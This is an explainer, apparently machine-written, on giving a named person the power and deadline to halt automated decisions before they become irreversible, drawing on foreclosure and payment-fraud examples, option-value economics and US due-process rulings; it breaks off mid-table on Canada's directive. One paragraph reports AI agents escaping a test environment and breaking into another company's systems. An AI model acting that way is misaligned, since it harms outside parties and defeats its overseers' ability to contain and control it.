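# Naming a human who can stop automated decisions before they become irreversible

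## What it means to name someone who can stop an automated decision

Stop authority is a particular person's recognised power to halt an automated decision or system without first getting permission. An organisation that uses software to grant loans, pay benefits, approve medical treatment or move money can give that power to a named employee and set a deadline for using it. The deadline falls before the point of no return, after which the outcome is impossible or much harder to undo.

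### One borrower's file

This example is invented and simplified. A woman loses her overtime shifts and misses three mortgage payments. Her servicer, the company that collects the payments, runs its late accounts through software, which flags her loan as delinquent. She applies for a loan modification, a change to the terms, such as a lower rate or a longer repayment period, that would reduce her monthly payment to an amount she can afford. The software calculates her income from last year's payslips, which include the overtime she has since lost, finds that she is above the income limit, and sends a refusal. Thirty days later it refers her file to an outside law firm, which starts foreclosure, the legal process by which a lender has the home sold to recover the debt. Some months after that, the house goes to the highest bidder at an auction.

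When her loan is flagged, almost anyone in the servicer's default department could stop the process. So far there is only a code in a database and perhaps a late fee, and a clerk who phones her and hears about the lost shifts can correct both. After the refusal, only an underwriter, the employee who judges whether a borrower qualifies, or the underwriter's manager can stop it. Stopping it still helps her completely, because somebody corrects the income, the software recalculates, and she keeps the house on terms she can afford.

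The referral moves the work to a law firm, so switching off the servicer's software now does nothing for this borrower. The lawyers will keep filing papers until somebody with authority over them tells them to stop. A Gulf News opinion piece on shutting down AI systems describes the same problem with payments, where stopping the software that sent a payment instruction may not cancel the instruction. Perhaps one manager at the servicer can recall a file from the law firm, but by then the legal fees are mounting.

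On the morning of the auction, that manager can still call off the sale by telephone. By the afternoon, the house has been sold to a stranger and a call can no longer help. The borrower may be able to sue, and how final the sale is depends on local law, but for practical purposes it is irreversible. Dozens of people could have helped her at the start, but by the end only the manager could, and the process included no warning to the manager that time was running out.

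### Gate, window, override, halt, appeal

The servicer could have put people into this process in several ways, all of which might appear in its brochures as "human review".

With an approval gate, an action waits until a person approves it. For example, the software drafts a refusal, but it isn't sent until an underwriter approves it. A veto window is a period in which a person may stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. For example, the software lists the files due to go to the lawyers on Friday, and a manager may pull any of them before then. The two can look the same on a screen, with a queue of files and a button beside each. But if the person responsible falls ill, the refusals pile up unsent, while the files all go to the lawyers.

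Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, base their classification of human involvement on this difference. They point out that an influential older scale of automation puts the two arrangements on adjacent levels, as though they differed only in degree. At level 5 the computer acts "if the human approves", and at level 6 it allows a limited time for a veto. Baum and Laux argue that the person's causal role changes in kind between the two. With a gate, no output can occur without the person's approval, whereas with a veto window the output occurs unless the person intervenes. A mandatory sign-off therefore remains a gate however mechanical it becomes. An underwriter who clicks through two hundred refusals in a morning is a necessary cause of each one but, in Baum and Laux's terms, is not overseeing any of them.

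Gates and windows determine when a person can act, but interventions also differ in how much they affect. An override replaces or disregards the system's output in a single case. The underwriter enters the right income and grants one borrower her modification, while everyone else who lost overtime that spring is still refused. A halt stops the system, or a class of its actions. Somebody notices the payslip problem and orders that no refusal based on last year's overtime be sent until the calculation is right. EU law lists the two powers separately, as the European Commission's *Article 14* page on the AI Act shows. Some interventions fall between the two. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) includes temporary changes to a system's data or thresholds among its kinds of intervention. The servicer could, for example, extend the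 time before referral from thirty days to ninety while somebody checks the income figures.

An appeal is a review that the affected person requests after the decision. Its great advantage is that the borrower can start it herself, but she has to read the letter, spot the wrong income figure and write back in time. Unless the servicer suspends the foreclosure while it considers her appeal, she could win after the house has already been sold.

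| | When a person acts | If nobody acts | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Before the action, while the system waits | Nothing happens | The action awaiting approval |
| Veto window | Before the action, within a fixed period | The action goes ahead | The action due to go ahead |
| Override | Once there is an output to replace | The output stands | One case |
| Halt | At any time while the system runs | The system carries on, repeated errors included | The system, or a class of its actions |
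| Appeal | After the decision, at the affected person's request | The decision stands | Usually one case |

The third column is a design choice more often than it appears to be. A system can be set to cancel an action when the time limit expires, rather than carry it out. An essay from the Modern War Institute on military AI proposes that a system should wait for a limited period before a high-stakes action and abort if no one authorises it. A servicer could run its auctions the same way, taking each sale off the calendar unless a named manager confirms it the day before. The delayed sales would cost money, but no one would lose a house because an employee was in hospital for a week.

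### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Most discussion of this subject uses three other terms. A human in the loop must contribute before the system's decision can take effect. A human on the loop watches a system that runs without help and can step in. A human in command has power over the whole system, including whether to use it. The European Commission's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI present all three as ways to achieve proper oversight.

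The servicer could truthfully claim all three, since it has an underwriter in the loop on refusals, a manager on the loop for referrals and a chief executive in command overall. It still sells the house. None of the terms specifies who may stop the foreclosure or sets a deadline.

The word "loop" is part of the trouble. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, says that many people who use the term never define which loop they mean. One person can be in one loop and on another. Baum and Laux give the example of a driver whose car asks her to confirm each lane change but picks its own route unless she objects. She is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. A single label for the whole car, or for the whole servicing system, hides that difference.

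Being in the loop also does not guarantee the power to stop a decision. Nguyen (2026) writes in *Who May Command?* that human-in-the-loop "describes a position", and that the person in it may receive more requests than anyone could examine, or get a choice only after the consequential action has begun.

When the person can intervene also matters. Baum and Laux's "on the loop" includes a supervisor who reads through the week's referrals every Monday and adjusts the settings. That supervisor may do a lot of good for next week's borrowers but, in that role, can do nothing about a file that went to the lawyers on Friday. Baum and Laux do distinguish people who can intervene before the output takes effect, however many hours or days that allows, from people who can't. But they count both as "on the loop", so somebody who hears only that there is a human on the loop can't tell whether that human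 can intervene in time.

### A place, a name and a path

The servicer needs an identified point of no return, a named person and an escalation path, rather than a label. The escalation path sets out who hears a concern and in what order, how long each person has to answer, and what happens if they don't. In the borrower's case, the auction might be at ten on Tuesday, and until then the head of default servicing could cancel it with one call to the law firm. A clerk who doubts a file would tell the team leader, who would have four hours to answer. If the team leader didn't answer, the clerk would go to the head of default servicing. If the head didn't answer either by noon on Monday, the law firm would postpone the sale.

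A named person can still fail to stop a decision in time if nobody has identified when it becomes irreversible. For example, a clerk reports an error in a borrower's income, and the report correctly goes to the head of default servicing. But the head of default servicing believes the borrower is safe until she is evicted, and so schedules the review for Thursday, when it is too late to reverse the decision.

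Without a named person, everyone can know the deadline, but concerns go to a shared mailbox or a committee's agenda. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that accountability spread across a committee tends to delay action when speed matters most, and that few banks can say who may stop a faulty AI system. They work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance services to banks, so their argument calls for some caution. Their evidence is a company survey of 230 American banking professionals, about 72% of whom named either shutdown protocols or regulatory reporting of AI failures as the area where they felt least prepared. This is consistent with their claim but doesn't quite establish it, because respondents can feel unprepared and still know whose job it is to stop a system.

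Anyone present may press an escalator's stop button. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders that the buttons were there, and when the same escalator trapped a second rider in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. Two accidents prove little, but they suggest that people need constant reminders of a power that belongs to everybody. A servicer with a few hundred employees can avoid this problem by naming one of them.

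Without an escalation path, the person who sees the error cannot reach the person who can act on it, so the call-centre worker who hears about the lost overtime has no one to tell. After a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2012, Perez writes, California required refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to give the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. The rule for what happens when no one answers matters as much as the list of people to contact. OpenAI now tells staff who respond to serious alerts about its AI systems to pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Under that rule, the unanswered question at the invented servicer would have stopped the auction.

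### Where the idea comes from

Engineers and lawmakers worked on ways to stop machines long before anyone applied the idea to decisions. Perez traces American law on this back to at least 1893, when Congress required interstate railroads to fit brakes that let the engineer control a train's speed. Like the brake, an emergency stop lets one person end something that is already running. Banking contributed dual approval, which keeps one person from starting something alone. One employee enters a large payment and a second has to release it. Rules on human oversight of AI borrow from both practices. However, Perez finds that the EU AI Act requires a means of stopping high-risk systems without specifying who may order the stop.

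Mainly specialists discussed the question until AI agents became common. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as sending payments or deleting files, with limited human involvement. A person may no longer have a chance to read the system's output and decide what to do with it before the system acts. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two days later two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to shut them down. The bill would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). California's governor convened a panel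 on the same subject in September. The panel's recommendations would let state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

Much of the public argument about AI kill switches has been over whether they are technically possible. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a centre for AI research at Berkeley, raised a different problem in an interview with Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*: "The problem is, there are people involved." Those people would have to judge when a shutdown is warranted, possibly before they have all the facts. For ordinary companies, IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated* raises the more mundane question of whether the button belongs to the vendor that supplied the software or to the customer's own head of IT. The federal bill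 focuses on the most powerful models and on catastrophic harm, so it would not answer that question for a mortgage servicer. The servicer has to choose someone itself and make sure its contracts let that person act.

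## Why the last reversible moment matters

Once the auction starts at ten o'clock, finding the error in the borrower's file can no longer save her house, even though the error and her income are the same as before. Economists and judges have both argued for checking a decision before it becomes irreversible. Economists point to the value of information that has yet to arrive, and judges point to people who lose something they need while a dispute over it goes on.

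### The value of being able to respond

The economic argument began with land development. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered whether to develop an area of wilderness when development is permanent and nobody knows yet how much people will value the area in its natural state. An owner who waits will learn more about that value before deciding whether to build, while an owner who builds at once can't act on anything learned later. Preserving the land therefore has a value beyond its expected benefits, which economists call quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year and called it the irreversibility effect. Both results hold even for someone who has no dislike of risk and cares only about the average outcome.

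Some invented numbers show where the value comes from. Suppose a servicer is about to auction a borrower's home. There is a 70% chance that she could not have kept up even a reduced payment, in which case the sale produces a net gain of $100,000 for everyone involved combined. There is a 30% chance that the software got her income wrong and she could have kept the house, in which case the sale produces a net loss of $200,000. Selling now is worth 0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $200,000 = $10,000 on average. If the servicer had to decide today and could not learn anything more, it should sell.

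Now suppose an underwriter can postpone the sale for a week and check the income. The postponement costs 5, and the check shows for certain whether the borrower could have paid. If not, the sale goes ahead a week late and still gains 100. If so, the software was wrong, and the servicer cancels the sale with no gain or loss. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 5 = 65.

The extra 55 comes from being able to cancel after finding out. It doesn't come from giving the possible loss of 200 more weight, because the figure of 10 for selling now already includes that loss.

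The result changes if the servicer can undo the sale cheaply. Suppose local law lets the borrower take the house back, so that a wrongful sale costs 10, including the expense of reversing it. Selling first is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 10 = 67, which is slightly better than waiting. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* likewise finds that, for business investment in general, uncertainty has no effect on the timing of an investment that the investor can reverse.

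In both versions the check helps only in the bad cases, where it prevents a loss. A servicer that would otherwise go ahead should therefore wait when

p × L > c,

where p is the chance of a bad case, L is the loss that cancelling prevents, and c is the cost of waiting. For the irreversible sale, p × L is 60, far more than the cost of 5. For the reversible sale it is only 3. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives companies a rule of the same form, which is to commit to an irreversible project only when putting it off costs more than waiting is expected to be worth.

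The reversible version, however, assumes that a wrongful sale comes to light by itself. If somebody has to run the same income check after every sale to find the wrongful ones, at the same cost of 5, selling first is worth 62 and waiting is better again. A reversible decision may in practice be final for the people it affects if nobody notices the error.

### When waiting does not pay

An irreversible step isn't always worth delaying. Changing one assumption at a time in the auction example gives these values:

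| | Sell now | Wait and check |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 65 |
| Wrongful sale costs 10 in total | 67 | 65 |
| Software is wrong in 1% of cases | 97 | 94 |
| Check reveals nothing | 10 | 5 |
| Delay destroys the whole gain | 10 | −5 |

If the software is wrong in only one of every hundred sales, checking every file costs more than it saves, even though a wrongful sale still can't be undone. With these numbers, the break-even error rate is 2.5%. Below that, the servicer would do better to check only the files that show signs of trouble, provided it can identify them cheaply.

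A check that reveals nothing only adds its cost. *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) defines a signal as providing no information when it is statistically independent of what the decision maker wants to know. An underwriter who approves every sale or cancels sales at random fits this definition. A fallible but useful underwriter usually falls between 5 and 65, depending on how often she is right.

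Accurate information can also have no value if it doesn't change what anyone does. In one of Epstein's models, a planner decides whether to pave farmland for highways, which is irreversible, and will receive news about the land's future value before deciding whether to pave more. If the planner would do the same thing on hearing either of two pieces of news, being unable to tell them apart makes no difference to the first decision. The same applies to an underwriter who discovers the income error on Monday but can't postpone Tuesday's auction. The servicer has paid for her check but will sell the house whatever she finds. The check would be useful only if somebody could stop the sale in response.

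Epstein mainly asked whether people who expect better information should always keep more options open. For an all-or-nothing choice, he proved that expecting better information never makes the irreversible option more attractive. Once the house is sold, no one can act on new information, so the expected value of selling doesn't depend on how much the servicer expects to learn. Better information can raise the value of holding on but can't lower it.

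The result can fail when people choose how much to commit. Epstein considered someone who divides her wealth between spending now and saving, and who will learn more about investment returns before making a later investment. The chance to use that information gives her a reason to save more, because she can't invest money she has already spent. But better information also makes her savings more productive, so she can afford to spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly she dislikes risks to a given share of her wealth. In Epstein's model, she saves more if it is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is 1. He found a similar ambiguity for a company that must order machinery before it knows the price of its product and can hire workers after learning more.

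Later economists have disagreed about how much this matters. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) argues that the effect holds more widely than most economists recognise, though it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product whose use may turn out to cause harm, and found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies cutting back earlier only under conditions they call "quite restrictive but plausible".

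Epstein's proof covers a single auction because bidding in it is an all-or-nothing choice. A lender deciding what share of its applications to send through new software this month is choosing an amount, and for that kind of choice the economics of irreversibility doesn't guarantee that starting small is wise, though it may be.

Delay can also cause irreversible harm. A tumour may become inoperable while an insurer's staff spend two weeks checking whether software was right to approve an operation. Money may reach an account from which nobody can recover it while an analyst reads the file on a payment that a bank's software flagged as fraud. This is the most general objection to stopping things for review, and sometimes it is decisive. In the auction example, waiting is worth −5 if the week's delay destroys the whole gain. But because the check is so reliable and errors are so common, the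 gain would have to fall from 100 to about 21 before waiting was no better than selling now.

The bank can often freeze the suspicious payment before investigating it. It can release a frozen payment within the hour, but it may never recover one that has left. However, a freeze that lasts too long can also do irreversible harm, since a tenant whose rent is stuck for a month may lose her flat. The decision about the operation is harder because both surgery and delay can do permanent harm, and somebody has to compare the two.

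These calculations add up everyone's gains and losses, but the servicer may count only its own. Suppose the servicer gets the 100 and the borrower bears the whole 200 loss. Selling now is then worth 0.7 × 100 = 70 to the servicer and waiting is worth 65, so it will skip the check, even though the check would leave everyone together 55 better off. This is one reason the timing of a review can't always be left to the party that wants to go ahead.

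### A hearing before the loss

The US Supreme Court considered a series of such cases between 1969 and 1976. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Fifth Amendment places the same limit on the federal government. Neither ordinarily applies to a private servicer's decision to refuse a loan modification, but both matter to public agencies and to private creditors who collect through courts and sheriffs.

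Christine Sniadach earned $65 a week in Milwaukee when a finance company sued her for $420. Before any hearing, the company made her employer withhold $31.59, according to *High Court Asked to Review Garnishment Procedures of Merchants and Finance Cos*, a press release from her lawyers at the NAACP Legal Defense Fund. The lawyers estimated that American creditors garnished wages (took them directly from employers) about four million times a year. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Sniadach v. Family Finance Corp* (1969), a Wisconsin court clerk issued a summons at the request of the creditor's lawyer, and serving it on the employer was enough to freeze half the worker's wages. The worker could get them back by winning the lawsuit. The Court held that Sniadach should have had a hearing first. It observed that garnishment had often cost people their jobs and could drive a family "to the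 wall" before anyone had established that they owed the money.

New York City's process for ending welfare payments already included what an agency could have called human review. A caseworker who doubted someone's eligibility discussed it with the recipient and then took it to a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and could submit a written statement. If that official also agreed, payments stopped at once. A full hearing came afterwards, and anyone who won received the missed payments.

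In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court found this inadequate, even though three people had considered the case before the payments stopped. Back pay after a successful appeal could come too late, because stopping the payments might deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". The Court added that losing the payments also makes the appeal harder to win, since someone struggling to afford food and rent is in a poor position to fight a welfare office.

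The Court required notice of the reasons, a chance to speak to the decision maker and question adverse witnesses, and a decision maker who had not taken part in the original decision. Recipients could bring a lawyer, but the state did not have to provide one. The Court reasoned that many recipients could not write effectively, and that a written statement did not let them respond to whatever the official thought important.

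The ruling could also cause the state an irreversible loss, because, as the majority admitted, the state probably could not recover money it paid to ineligible people during the wait. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying even recipients who had committed deliberate fraud. The majority answered that prompt hearings would keep the cost down, and that mistakenly ending benefits did far more damage to a person with nothing else to live on than the delay did to the state.

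Margarita Fuentes bought a stove and a stereo on credit from the tyre company Firestone. She had paid for more than a year and owed about $200 when she and the company got into a dispute over servicing the stove. Firestone filled in the blanks on a set of forms, a court clerk signed and stamped them, and later that day a deputy sheriff and a Firestone agent took both items from her home. In a companion case from Pennsylvania, a deputy sheriff who was fighting his former wife for custody of their son used a similar procedure to have the boy's clothes, furniture and toys seized.

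In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a hearing must come "at a time when the deprivation can still be prevented". The goods were only a stove and a stereo, and the law let Fuentes reclaim them within three days by posting a bond for twice their value. The Court still required a prior hearing because a later one could return the goods or award damages but could not undo a wrongful taking that had already happened. The ruling goes further than the option-value argument, which gives no reason to wait when a decision is easy to reverse.

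The clerk's signature didn't help Firestone, because the Court required a hearing to be "a real test" of the creditor's claim and the clerk had tested nothing. Firestone had also posted a bond, which it would lose if its claim failed, but the Court said the bond showed only how strongly a creditor believed in its own case. People with money at stake are often sincerely wrong about their rights, and a servicer that trusts its software's income figure can be wrong in much the same way.

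The Court allowed seizure without a prior hearing where delay would cause harm. It listed earlier cases on contaminated food, mislabelled drugs, failing banks, taxes and war supplies. In each, there was an important public interest and a special need for speed, and a government official had decided under a narrow law that the seizure was necessary. Private debt collection in Florida and Pennsylvania met none of these conditions, though the Court accepted that a creditor might sometimes be able to show that a debtor was about to hide or destroy the goods.

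*Fuentes* was a four-to-three decision, and the Court soon relaxed its rule. In *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1974), it upheld a Louisiana procedure that let a judge order the seizure of goods after an alleged default without first notifying the debtor.

### Why Eldridge lost

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and a back problem. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that it had tentatively found him no longer disabled. He replied that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. His benefits stopped that summer, and he sued, relying on *Goldberg*, but lost.

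In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), Justice Powell set out the test that American courts still use to decide what process a person must receive. Courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken loss under the existing procedure together with the probable value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including the burden of those safeguards. The private interest roughly corresponds to L in the auction example, the risk of a mistake to p, and the burden on the government to c. Courts don't put numbers on these factors, but both methods judge a check by whether it would prevent enough harm to justify its burden.

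In weighing the private interest, Powell noted that disability benefits do not depend on financial need. Someone who loses them may have savings, a working spouse or a private pension, and may qualify for welfare if the family becomes poor enough. A claimant who wins later receives full back pay. He conceded that the wait could cause real hardship, since a final decision after a hearing took more than a year and a disabled person could hardly take a temporary job.

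Powell thought the risk of error was lower than in welfare cases. Disability decisions usually depended on medical reports, which doctors can present well in writing, whereas welfare decisions often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth. Eldridge had also received the reasons in advance and could have seen his file and submitted more evidence. The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes, proposing reversal rates that ranged from 3.3% overall to 58.6% for one group of appealed decisions. Powell gave these figures limited weight, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

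Finally, holding a full hearing before every cutoff would cost money, and most people would ask for one if their payments continued until it was held. Powell warned that the money might come from other people who deserved help. He concluded that the written exchange before the cutoff was enough and that the hearing could come afterward.

Eldridge was worse off than this reasoning would suggest. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that, according to the oral argument, the loss of benefits had led to foreclosure on the family's home. Their furniture had also been repossessed, and Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. Powell's opinion holds that procedures should reflect the risk of error in the general run of cases, "not the rare exceptions". That makes sense for a national rule, but it leaves out people like Eldridge, for whom a usually temporary loss becomes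 permanent. An organisation can keep an inexpensive written procedure for most cases and still give someone the power to stop a decision in an unusual one.

If a public agency had made the invented borrower's loan, her claim would look stronger than Eldridge's in some respects. She stands to lose her home directly, the software's mistake is easy to correct, and an underwriter could check her recent payslips in perhaps an hour. *Mathews* wouldn't necessarily entitle her to a courtroom-style hearing before the auction. A letter that showed the income figure and gave her time to dispute it might be enough, provided someone read her reply before the sale.

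### Harm that money cannot repair

Judges also deal with irreversible steps when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, a court order that preserves the situation until trial. American courts generally consider whether the applicant is likely to win, whether she would suffer irreparable harm without the order, how the hardship to each side compares, and whether the order would serve the public interest. Harm is irreparable when a later judgment, usually for money, could not adequately compensate for it.

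A late fee is a poor reason for an injunction because the lender can refund it. The imminent sale of a family home is a much better reason. The borrower might win damages a year later, but she wouldn't get the same house back, and her children might have changed schools by then. Even so, irreparable harm alone doesn't entitle her to an injunction, and the judge may let the sale proceed if she has almost no chance of winning her case.

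Eldridge's case shows the same limit in a different setting. Powell accepted that Eldridge had at least a plausible claim of harm that retroactive benefits could not repair. That was one reason the Court agreed to hear his constitutional challenge before he had finished the agency's own appeals, though it then rejected the challenge.

### What neither argument settles

Under both the economic and legal arguments, the review must come before the decision becomes irreversible and must be able to change the outcome. Both involve weighing the harm a review might prevent against the drawbacks of delay. Finding the right step in a real process is a separate problem, and software can make it harder in benefit systems, where payments may stop before anyone looks at a file.

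Neither argument shows that a human must carry out the review. In Epstein's model, the information is a signal that arrives between two decisions. It could come from an underwriter, a new payslip or a second program that compares the income figure with tax records. If the second program found more errors at the same cost, it would be the better choice on economic grounds. The courts assumed human decision makers, and in *Fuentes* the Supreme Court wrote of evaluation by "a neutral official". But the justices were comparing hearings with paperwork and had no reason to consider whether a machine could provide a hearing.

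Neither argument requires one named person. A panel or any of several underwriters on duty could cancel an auction, as long as they acted in time. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court barred anyone who had taken part in the original determination from deciding whether it should stand. The obvious candidate at the servicer is the head of default servicing, who can stop the sale with one telephone call, but the *Goldberg* rule could exclude her if she had approved the refusal herself.

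## How to find the point of no return in a process

The servicer's point of no return is easy to find because an auction has a date and an hour. In many automated processes, the point is harder to see. Money leaves in a batch at the end of the day, a database overwrites its last backup overnight, or a deadline for appeals passes without anyone noticing. To find the point of no return, someone has to list the steps and ask whether anybody could undo each one.

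### Mapping the steps

A payment process is a simpler example than a mortgage. In this invented case, a wholesaler uses software to pay its suppliers. One morning a fraudster posing as a supplier emails the wholesaler new bank details. The software accepts them, and at 17:00 it releases the day's payment file to the bank, including $40,000 for the fraudster.

The wholesaler first lists every action whose results other people or other software may act on. These include payments, letters, court filings, deletions and changes to shared records. A calculation that stays inside the software doesn't count, because staff can run it again. For each action, the wholesaler records who can reverse it, what that costs, how long it remains possible and how soon anyone would notice an error.

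| Action | Who can reverse it | Cost | For how long | When an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00: changes the bank details in the supplier records | Any accounts clerk | A few minutes' work | In time to help, until the money leaves | When somebody phones the supplier |
| 17:00: releases the payment file | The receiving bank, if the money is still there | Legal fees and probably most of the $40,000 | A few hours at best | That evening if the supplier reads its payment notice, otherwise in about a month |
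| 17:05: emails a payment notice to the supplier's usual address | Any accounts clerk, with a correction | A few minutes' work | Indefinitely | When the supplier reads it |
| Midnight: deletes the fraudster's email | The IT department, from a backup | An hour's work | Seven days | When an investigator asks for it |

The wholesaler then picks a loss and works up from the bottom of the table, asking whether stopping each action would still prevent that loss. Stopping the deletion or the notice wouldn't save the $40,000, but stopping the release would, so the release is the point of no return for the money. A process can have a different point of no return for each loss. For the evidence, it comes a week later, when the IT department overwrites the backup.

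The table also shows that naming someone to stop the file would achieve nothing by itself. Nobody finds the error before that evening, so the named person has no reason to act at 17:00. The wholesaler needs a check that finds the error sooner, such as a phone call to the supplier's old number whenever its bank details change.

Some errors never come to light by themselves. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *De-Risking Automated Decisions*, describe a bank whose software predicts which loan applicants will repay. Such a bank soon learns which approved borrowers default, but if it refuses an applicant who would have repaid, she goes elsewhere and its records don't show the mistake. Caetano and colleagues also warn that managers and auditors may be unable to read the rules that a machine-learning system generates, and that the system may keep no record of its reasons. For wrongful refusals,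 the entry in the last column is therefore "never", unless somebody re-examines a sample of refusals before they go out.

Even the owner of a system may be slow to learn what it has done. Hugging Face stopped the July 2026 break-in without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later, according to Perez.

The list should also include cases in which the software appears to do nothing. A hiring tool that passes only its top candidates to a recruiter also rejects everyone else. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, describes a recruiter who reviews every candidate's score and responses before making the final decision. The ICO wants this review to extend beyond the high scorers. If the recruiter sees only the top twenty, the point of no return for the others may come when someone accepts the job.

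The person who completes the table may be too optimistic. Caetano and colleagues argue, partly from conversations with risk and compliance staff, that organisations have incentives to underestimate risk where the assessment leaves room for discretion. The manager who bought the payment software may sincerely believe that the bank can return a payment, but the bank's operations staff will know better. The wholesaler can also test the answer by sending a small payment to an account it controls at another bank and trying to get it back.

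### How a step becomes final

An action is technically irreversible when nobody has the means to restore what was there before, and erasing data is the clearest case. The point of no return may come later than it seems, because a deleted file can be restored until its backup is also gone. It can also come sooner. If someone emails a customer's medical file to a stranger, deleting the sent email doesn't remove the copy the stranger has saved.

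A step is legally final when people could still physically undo it but the law no longer requires them to. The buyer at the foreclosure auction could hand back the keys, but after a valid sale he may have no obligation to. A step can also become legally final without anyone acting, when the time for an appeal runs out, so the table needs rows for dates as well as for the software's actions.

Practical irreversibility means that a decision can be reversed, but reversing it doesn't restore what the person lost. An insurer can quickly withdraw its refusal to pay for a drug, but a patient who has been ill for six weeks without it may never fully recover. A borrower may win her case two years after losing her home. This kind of loss often happens before the legal deadline for challenging the decision. A supplier may have years to sue a wholesaler over an unpaid invoice, yet go out of business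 because it couldn't pay its staff on Friday. The wholesaler would have to ask the supplier when its cash will run out, because its own engineers and lawyers only know when a backup will be deleted or a claim will expire.

Decisions that are each harmless can also add up to harm. Suppose a small supplier has $30,000 in reserve and invoices a wholesaler $2,000 every working day. The wholesaler's software, set to conserve cash, starts paying one working day late, which leaves the supplier $2,000 short, and then adds another day each month. After fifteen months, payments are fifteen working days late and the supplier's reserve is gone. All fifteen changes would look safe in the table, because each delayed payments by only one more day and the wholesaler could have reversed it the next morning.

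The wholesaler needs a limit on the total instead, such as a rule that a manager must look at any supplier whose payments are more than five days late. It can't see its suppliers' reserves, so it has to set the limit well below the level at which most would be in trouble. According to Alan Turing Institute guidance on assessing effects on human rights, cumulative harms can be much harder to identify than those a project causes directly, and finding them may require further research and expert advice.

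A right to compensation doesn't make any of these harms reversible. The Alan Turing Institute cites the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which judge the severity of a harm partly by "remediability", meaning whether people can be restored to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. A prompt insurance payment of $40,000 would meet that standard for the wholesaler, but damages two years later would not meet it for the supplier that closed. To collect those damages, its former owner would have to discover what the software did, prove that it caused her loss and find a defendant able to pay. Insurance and damages belong in the table's cost column, and shouldn't be listed as ways to reverse the step.

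### When the warning has to arrive

The person with stop authority needs time to decide, and the stop needs time to work. A concern must therefore reach that person no later than

latest alert = point of no return − time to decide − time for the stop to take effect.

Suppose the wholesaler's finance manager needs 30 minutes to look into a suspicious payment, and recalling the file from the queue takes another 20. The file goes out at 17:00, so she must have the alert by 16:10. If it reaches her at 16:25, she orders the recall at 16:55 and the file leaves before the recall is complete.

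"A 20-minute recall" could also mean that the bank promises to cancel any file within 20 minutes after its release, which would move the point of no return to 17:20. If the recall still took 20 minutes, the latest alert would be 16:30. A wholesaler that mistakes the processing time for a grace period will set its deadline 20 minutes too late.

The wholesaler should set both durations close to the longest it expects, not the average. If the manager takes more than 30 minutes half the time, half of the alerts that arrive at 16:10 will come too late. Her decision time should include any wait for her to return from a meeting. Office hours also matter. If a file goes out at 09:00 on Monday, when the office opens, and both the decision and the recall need staff who leave at 17:00 on Friday, the alert must arrive by 16:10 on Friday. The wholesaler would get better figures by timing a rehearsed recall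 than by asking people how long they think it takes.

Any check meant to trigger the alert has to finish before the deadline. A daily fraud report that runs at 16:30, after the deadline, can't stop a payment however accurate it is, but the same report run at 15:30 could.

If the software sends each payment two seconds after approving it, a manager who needs 50 minutes to respond would have to receive the alert before the software made its decision, so no veto window can work. AI agents raise the same problem. The wholesaler can require human approval before each payment, hold payments for a while after the software approves them, or accept that some losses will be final.

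### Reversibility in official schemes

Canada's government uses reversibility to help decide how much human involvement a whole system needs. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that federal bodies use to make decisions about people, or assessments that feed into those decisions. Before putting a system into use, a department completes a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score places the system at one of four levels. In its 2023 form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* described them as follows:

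| Level | Typical impacts | Human involvement | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | None required in individual decisions | No approval required |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | None required in individual decisions | No approval required |
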